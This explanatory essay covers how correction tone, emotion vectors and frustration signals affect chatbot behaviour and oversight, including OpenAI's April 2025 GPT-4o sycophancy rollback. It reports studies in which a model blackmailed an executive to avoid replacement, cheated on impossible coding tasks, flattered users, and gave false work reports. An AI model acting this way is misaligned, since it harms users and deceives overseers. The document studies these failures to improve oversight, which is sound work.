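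A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% on harmful requests, so a better score there doesn't show that a model corrects its mistakes. On tests that require correct answers, LLaVA's gains were mostly small: between 1 and 2 percentage points on questions about whether an object is in a picture, 1.2 points on mathematics with pictures, and a larger 7.3 points on one test of fine visual differences. The other main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, improved from 51% to 80% on the object questions, but the researchers credit this to the verification stage, which fixed the model's badly unbalanced answers.

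They also had a model rate how cautious another model's written reasoning was, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.31 without intervention, 4.22 with a plain instruction and 4.50 with emotion. The plain instruction produced about three-quarters of the increase seen with emotion.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A developer can also look for the effects of emotion in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", the researchers had the model write short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded each emotion's characteristic pattern of activity, which they call an emotion vector.

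The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level, changing only the number, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less.

To find out whether the vectors influence behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened them, which is known as steering. They did this in two situations:

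- In programming tasks that no honest solution could complete, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. Strengthening it led to more cheating, while strengthening "calm" led to less.
- In a fictional company, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. An early, unreleased version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely behaves this way.

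These experiments suggest that feedback can activate the "desperate" vector without a harsh tone, because a failed software test is about as unemotional as feedback can be. A developer who removed every insult from the corrections but kept assigning impossible tasks would leave this cause of cheating in place. The experiments didn't, however, compare harsh feedback with polite feedback.

Anthropic's findings on emotion vectors give no reason to think that an insult puts a model in a lasting bad mood. The company reports that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is currently processing or about to write, and don't persistently track the model's state. However, an insult remains in the text of a conversation, so it could keep affecting replies until the conversation ends.

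The tone of a model's reply is a poor guide to whether a correction has done harm. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more often and produced capitalised outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the model sometimes wrote in composed, methodical prose.

Soothing a model may also cause problems. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led to sycophancy. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that suppressing pleasant emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Activating "calm" therefore encouraged sycophancy in one setting, although it reduced cheating in another. But steering a model through these patterns is far more forceful than choosing kinder words, so it would be premature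 to conclude that saying "please" makes a model sycophantic.

### Models under repeated rejection

The shoe customer had to give the size three times, so the chatbot had several answers rejected in a row. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested how models respond to repeated rejection. On a set of puzzles, 0.8% of first replies from Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or higher on the paper's frustration scale, compared with 34.2% by the fifth reply. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, showed a similar but smaller increase.

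In the paper's main tests, only Google's Gemma and Gemini models showed strong negative emotions. So rejection doesn't inevitably produce this reaction, and developers can probably influence it through training. A correction that works well with one company's model also may not work as well with another's.

A model can show signs of frustration without doing worse work. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found that bare rejection made the model's replies sound more frustrated in all three settings tested. One reply apologised "deeply and sincerely" for its "repeated failures". Rejection also led to more rule-breaking, which the researchers could partly predict from signs of frustration and desperation in the model's internal activity. But rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

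The researchers then trained the model on 6,000 of its own correct, calmly narrated solutions to school mathematics problems and 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points (uncertainty range 1.12 to 2.46). The model's continued ability to correct mistakes depended on the error-fixing examples. Two other methods reduced frustration as much but damaged that ability, so a developer who checked only whether the model sounded calmer could make it worse at correcting mistakes.

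### Upset users and wrong corrections

Adding emotional context to a user's message can also make a model less likely to criticise the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found this effect in models' replies to first-person accounts of conflicts with other people. A judging model decided whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Even partial or conditional blame counted, and the judge had to ignore politeness and sympathy, so a kind reply could still count as critical.

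How a model was trained can make this worse. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained to be warm were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' false beliefs, and the effect was largest when users expressed sadness.

Neither study tested corrections of a model's own answers, but the same weakness would matter there. Suppose the chatbot correctly says that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a distraught customer insists that the limit is 60. If the chatbot gave way to the customer's distress, it would replace a correct answer with a false one.

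A simple formula shows when making a model more responsive to corrections is worthwhile. Let p be the share of corrected answers that were actually wrong, f the chance that the model fixes a wrong answer when corrected, and g the chance that it abandons a right one. The change in accuracy is then

p × f − (1 − p) × g.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a plain correction fixes 70% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong, while a harsh correction fixes 80% of wrong answers and makes 40% of right answers wrong.

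| Corrected answers that were wrong | Gain from plain corrections | Gain from harsh corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 points | 80 points |
| 90% | 62 points | 68 points |
| 75% | 50 points | 50 points |
| 60% | 38 points | 32 points |

Harshness would help in a study that corrected only wrong answers. In practice, users also correct right answers, and a harsh tone would do more harm than good whenever fewer than three-quarters of the corrected answers were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk by using a verifier to decide when to ask for a second attempt, but no verifier checks the answer before a customer objects to it.

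### Whether harshness could matter to the model

Nobody knows whether language models can suffer. If they can, harsh feedback might be wrong even when it works. Anthropic says its findings don't show whether a model feels anything. A reply that sounds distressed is weak evidence of suffering, because models learned to write from people who have feelings.

The other measurements are also inconclusive. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, the indicators moved towards distress under rejection but differed in where the effect was largest, so they may not be measuring a single state. Training a model to sound calm wouldn't necessarily help, since Anthropic warns that it might only teach the model to mask the underlying patterns.

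Uncertainty about whether a chatbot can be harmed still gives people a modest reason not to abuse it, because they lose almost nothing by leaving out an insult. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a correction, because the customer would then get the wrong shoes.

### Writing a correction

Plain language is the best default for an employee of the shoe shop who writes corrections. No study here shows that rudeness reliably improves answers, and the large benefit from sadness was in refusing harmful requests. The evidence is better for stating what was wrong and how to fix it. In the experiment with deliberately damaged answers, the smaller model fixed far more errors when told how to fix them than when told only that the answer was wrong.

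Plain language doesn't require the employee to hide the verdict or how much the error matters. A useful correction might be:

> "You offered size 8, but the customer asked for size 9. This is the third time, and the shoes are for a race tomorrow. Use the size already given. If size 9 is out of stock, tell the customer."

The employee has removed the customer's exasperation but kept the two facts that explain it. The last sentence gives the chatbot an honest way to respond if it can't do what the customer wants. That seems sensible given the impossible programming tasks, although Anthropic didn't test such a sentence.

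Customers shouldn't have to write in this plain form. The chatbot needs their original messages during the conversation, partly so that it can respond decently to someone who is upset. Before the shop stores a message in the chatbot's memory or uses it for training, an employee or another model can rewrite it plainly, keeping any accusation such as "it lied to me about the stock".

The shop can also test tone on its own chatbot. It could write the same correction in plain, warm and harsh versions, apply each to both right and wrong answers, and count how many errors the chatbot fixes and how many correct answers it abandons. Each tone would need several wordings, because a single wording might do well for reasons other than tone.

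## Using unease and frustration in oversight

Employees' unease can be a useful warning even if it would be a bad reward for training a chatbot. If the shoe shop trained its chatbot to avoid making employees uneasy, the chatbot might learn to hide whatever caused the unease. Keeping employees' reactions out of training avoids rewarding the chatbot for hiding the cause.

Mistakes also do less harm this way, because a reward changes the chatbot whether or not anyone understands it, whereas an uneasy employee can read more conversations before anyone changes anything. If she was uneasy only because she had slept badly, the shop has lost an afternoon of her work.

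This protection depends on what the shop does with the warning. Suppose one in ten new versions has a serious fault, and a tester feels uneasy about 60% of the faulty versions and 15% of the sound ones. If the shop scraps every version that makes her uneasy and builds a new one, about 5% of the versions she accepts will be faulty, half the original rate.

Now suppose that instead of starting again, the developers soften the wording of a faulty version without finding the fault, then show it to her again. If she has a 40% chance of missing the fault each time, the version will get past her within three attempts 78% of the time. Her real chances of catching it are probably lower, because the developers keep removing the signs she reacted to. They are in effect training the chatbot, slowly and by hand, to avoid making her uneasy. As with choosing versions by their hearts, this pressure can build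 up over successive releases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company overruling its testers' unease is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the case.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls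 this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

Before the release, the update went through these checks, among others:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like it |
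| Expert testing | The impressions of experienced model designers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of them measured sycophancy.

The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

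OpenAI now says that launching was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other checks couldn't detect. It promised to consider blocking a launch if "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" pointed to problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a slightly different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but nobody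 recorded it as a finding. In that case, OpenAI had a specific claim that it could have tested before the launch.

The two accounts largely agree on the cause. Employees told the reporters that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An earlier warning came in March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These conversations would have counted as successes under a reward based on approval, but Altman found the emails strange enough to ask colleagues to look into them.

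### What OpenAI has changed since

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. In the GPT-5 system card, its report on the model's testing, OpenAI claims significant advances in minimising sycophancy. An update in October drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update cut by 65–80% the responses to distressed users that fell short of its standards. OpenAI also created new tests for the update, including a set for emotional reliance on the chatbot. These results are the company's own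 measurements, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter says that Altman later asked for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose among several tones.

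A company can reasonably offer a warmer tone to people who want one. But testers' doubts about tone deserve particular attention, because users' approval is again pushing the models in the direction that went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI has clearly added tests for the faults it missed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester's unease would now stop a launch if all the tests looked good.

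### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a tester's unease should change the shop's mind. The odds of a fault after a signal are

odds before × (chance of the signal with the fault / chance of the signal without it).

In the invented example above, 10% of versions have a fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. The tester is four times as likely to feel uneasy if there is a fault (60% against 15%), so unease raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

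Suppose the version then does well in a trial with customers. If the fault is flattery, customers may like it. Say that 80% of versions with the fault get good ratings, compared with 60% of versions without it. The good ratings then raise the odds again, to 16 to 27, or 37%. The same calculation for 1,000 versions looks like this:

| | With the fault | Without it | Share with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
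| All versions | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Tester uneasy | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Tester uneasy, ratings good | 48 | 81 | 37% |

So the good ratings slightly strengthen the warning. If customers disliked the fault, so that only 30% of faulty versions got good ratings, the chance of a fault would instead fall to 18%. The shop therefore has to ask whether customers would notice and mind the fault before it treats their approval as reassurance. The calculation also assumes that, once we know whether there is a fault, the tester's reaction doesn't help predict the customers' ratings.

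Good results on other tests don't necessarily lower the chance of flattery either. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. If flattering and honest versions of a model are equally likely to pass a maths test, passing it leaves the chance of flattery at 37%, and so would passing a hundred such tests.

A test aimed at the suspected fault is much more useful. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty versions and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. A failed test then raises the chance of a fault from 37% to 84%, and a pass lowers it to 6%. When the chance of a fault is 37%, a check that always found it would be worth running if releasing the fault would do more than about 2.7 times as much damage as running the check.

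Nobody knows the figures for real testers. A company could estimate them by recording every tester's reaction before each release and checking later which versions had faults.

### Monitoring users' frustration

Testers see only a small sample of what a chatbot does, so companies also watch for frustration among users. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked some of its code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, part of that code appears to search messages to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, for swear words, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating", and to log that the user was negative.

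Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the log doesn't affect the model's replies and only shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed part of this. Futurism's *Rage Counter* quotes him as saying the team charts the signal on a dashboard and uses it to judge whether people are having a good experience.

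Searching for a list of words takes little computing power but can miss nearly all frustration. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) compared several frustration detectors on 555 conversations with a working system that booked appointments and routed callers. Three experts had decided which users were frustrated.

| Detector | Frustrated conversations it found | Alarms that were correct |
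|---|---|---|
| List of swear words, insults and negative words | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment model reading the last message | 58% | 51% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole conversation | 96% | 74% |

The word list's perfect precision means little because it seems to have flagged only one or two conversations. These users wrote about three words at a time and often showed frustration by repeating themselves, as the shoe customer did. People may well swear more at a programming assistant. The language model's false alarms included long negotiations in which users calmly said "no" to one appointment after another.

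These results measure agreement with observers, and the three experts agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.48). Users' own reports are harder to predict. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. Models scored each message for signs of dissatisfaction, and the researchers measured how well the scores picked out the messages that followed a marked answer. Random scores would get 17.8% on this measure, and the best methods got about 33%. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods, especially with curt replies such as "SHORTER", but in one false alarm the user had only changed the subject.

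A detector this weak can't show whether a particular customer was unhappy. It can still help compare two versions of a chatbot, as long as it makes the same kinds of mistakes with both. It would mislead the shop if customers stopped swearing at the new version because it was more charming, even though it still got their size wrong. Small changes are also hard to see when the detector misses most frustrated customers. If 10,000 customers a week are frustrated and a word list catches 1% of them, the shop gets about 100 alarms, give or take 10 by chance, so it could easily miss a 10% rise in the number of frustrated customers.

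Some systems use frustration to choose which conversations to investigate. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that scores each sign of dissatisfaction by multiplying its weight by the detector's confidence that the sign is present. Explicit signs, such as a thumbs-down or a software error, have a weight of 1.0, and implicit ones, such as rephrasing or negative language, 0.8 or 0.5. The system looks for the root cause if there is an explicit sign or if the highest score reaches 0.7. If repetition has a weight of 0.8 and the detector is 90% sure that the shoe customer repeated a request, the score is 0.72, so the system investigates.

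Because only the highest score counts, no number of signs with a weight of 0.5 would be enough. The system also treats abandoning a conversation as an explicit sign, although Hernandez Caralt and colleagues note that people hang up for reasons unrelated to frustration.

An angry message is most useful when it also contains something the overseer can check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a programming agent that claimed to have fixed a database. The user restarted the server and told the agent that the same errors had returned. The agent then found that its repair had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

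The researchers collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the mistake. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. This gap overstates how well dissatisfaction reveals false reports in general, because the researchers selected cases in which the user objected. Users also can't complain about errors they don't notice. When the researchers checked 435 other reports against the agents' records, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. A company that investigated only complaints would probably miss many of these.

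Frustration data can also be used for other purposes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product in ways users neither expect nor consent to. If developers start training the chatbot to lower the number on the dashboard, it may learn to soothe customers without solving their problems, and overseers will no longer be able to tell the difference from the dashboard.

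### False alarms, shared taste and habituation

Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development, and that testers can struggle to tell what is wrong with them, or whether anything is. Asking more testers helps only if the company counts how many feel uneasy. Suppose each of 20 testers has a 15% chance of feeling uneasy about a sound version and a 60% chance of feeling uneasy about a faulty one. There is a 96% chance that at least one will feel uneasy about the sound version, so knowing that somebody felt uneasy is almost worthless as evidence of a fault. The number of uneasy testers is much more informative, since it would average 3 for a sound version and 12 for a faulty one.

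But this works only if the testers react independently. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who had absorbed the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Such people are good at noticing when a model departs from the company's intentions, but probably worse at noticing when those intentions are wrong. They may also all dislike a tone that suits customers. If 12 testers have the same taste, their 12 objections may be little more informative than one. The shop could ask some people outside the design team, and have everyone write down their reaction before discussing it.

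Testers also get used to faults. Someone who has spent a month with a flattering chatbot may find the next one normal if it flatters only slightly more. OpenAI's testers noticed that the April version felt off, but the version before it was already sycophantic, so they may have judged the new one against a poor standard. The shop could guard against this by keeping a much older version and having testers compare it with the new one without knowing which is which.

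### From unease to a decision

A company can turn unease into a claim it can test, rather than ignoring it or obeying it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which this eventually worked. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers and asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

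This didn't seem alarming at the time, and the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit worse. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress the goblins.

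The researcher's hunch was useful because people could count mentions of goblins. But the count didn't settle whether the model was overfamiliar, which was the users' complaint. The 175% rise also led to no fix, so the habit persisted in later models. Before counting, a company would do better to decide how large a rise would call for further investigation.

Take the shoe shop employee who felt uneasy about polite, accurate replies to customers who wanted refunds. The shop could handle her unease in four steps:

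1. **Record it.** She writes down which conversations bothered her and how strongly, before she sees the customers' ratings. She doesn't need to give a reason.
2. **Turn it into a claim.** She and a colleague read more conversations and suggest that the new version mentions exchanges before refunds more often than the old one.
3. **Test it.** The shop sends the same 200 refund requests to both versions. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote which reply counts how often an exchange comes first.
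4. **Decide.** If the new version does this 130 times and the old one 50 times, the shop delays the release and looks for the cause.

If the counts are about equal, the employee may have been mistaken, or the claim may not have described what bothered her. To find out which, she could read the test replies without knowing which version produced them. If the new version's replies still make her uneasy more often, the shop needs a different claim.

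If nobody can find a claim to test, the shop could set a deadline, bring in more readers, and release the version to a few customers first if a mistake would be easy to undo. For a chatbot that advises on medicines, weaker evidence would justify a longer delay, because an overdose is much harder to put right than a mistaken refund.

If the shop later trains the chatbot on the 200 refund requests, a good score on them will no longer show that the fault is gone. The chatbot may have learned to mention refunds first in reply to those requests while steering customers towards exchanges in some other way. The shop would need new requests for the next test, and preferably a tester who hadn't helped write the old ones.
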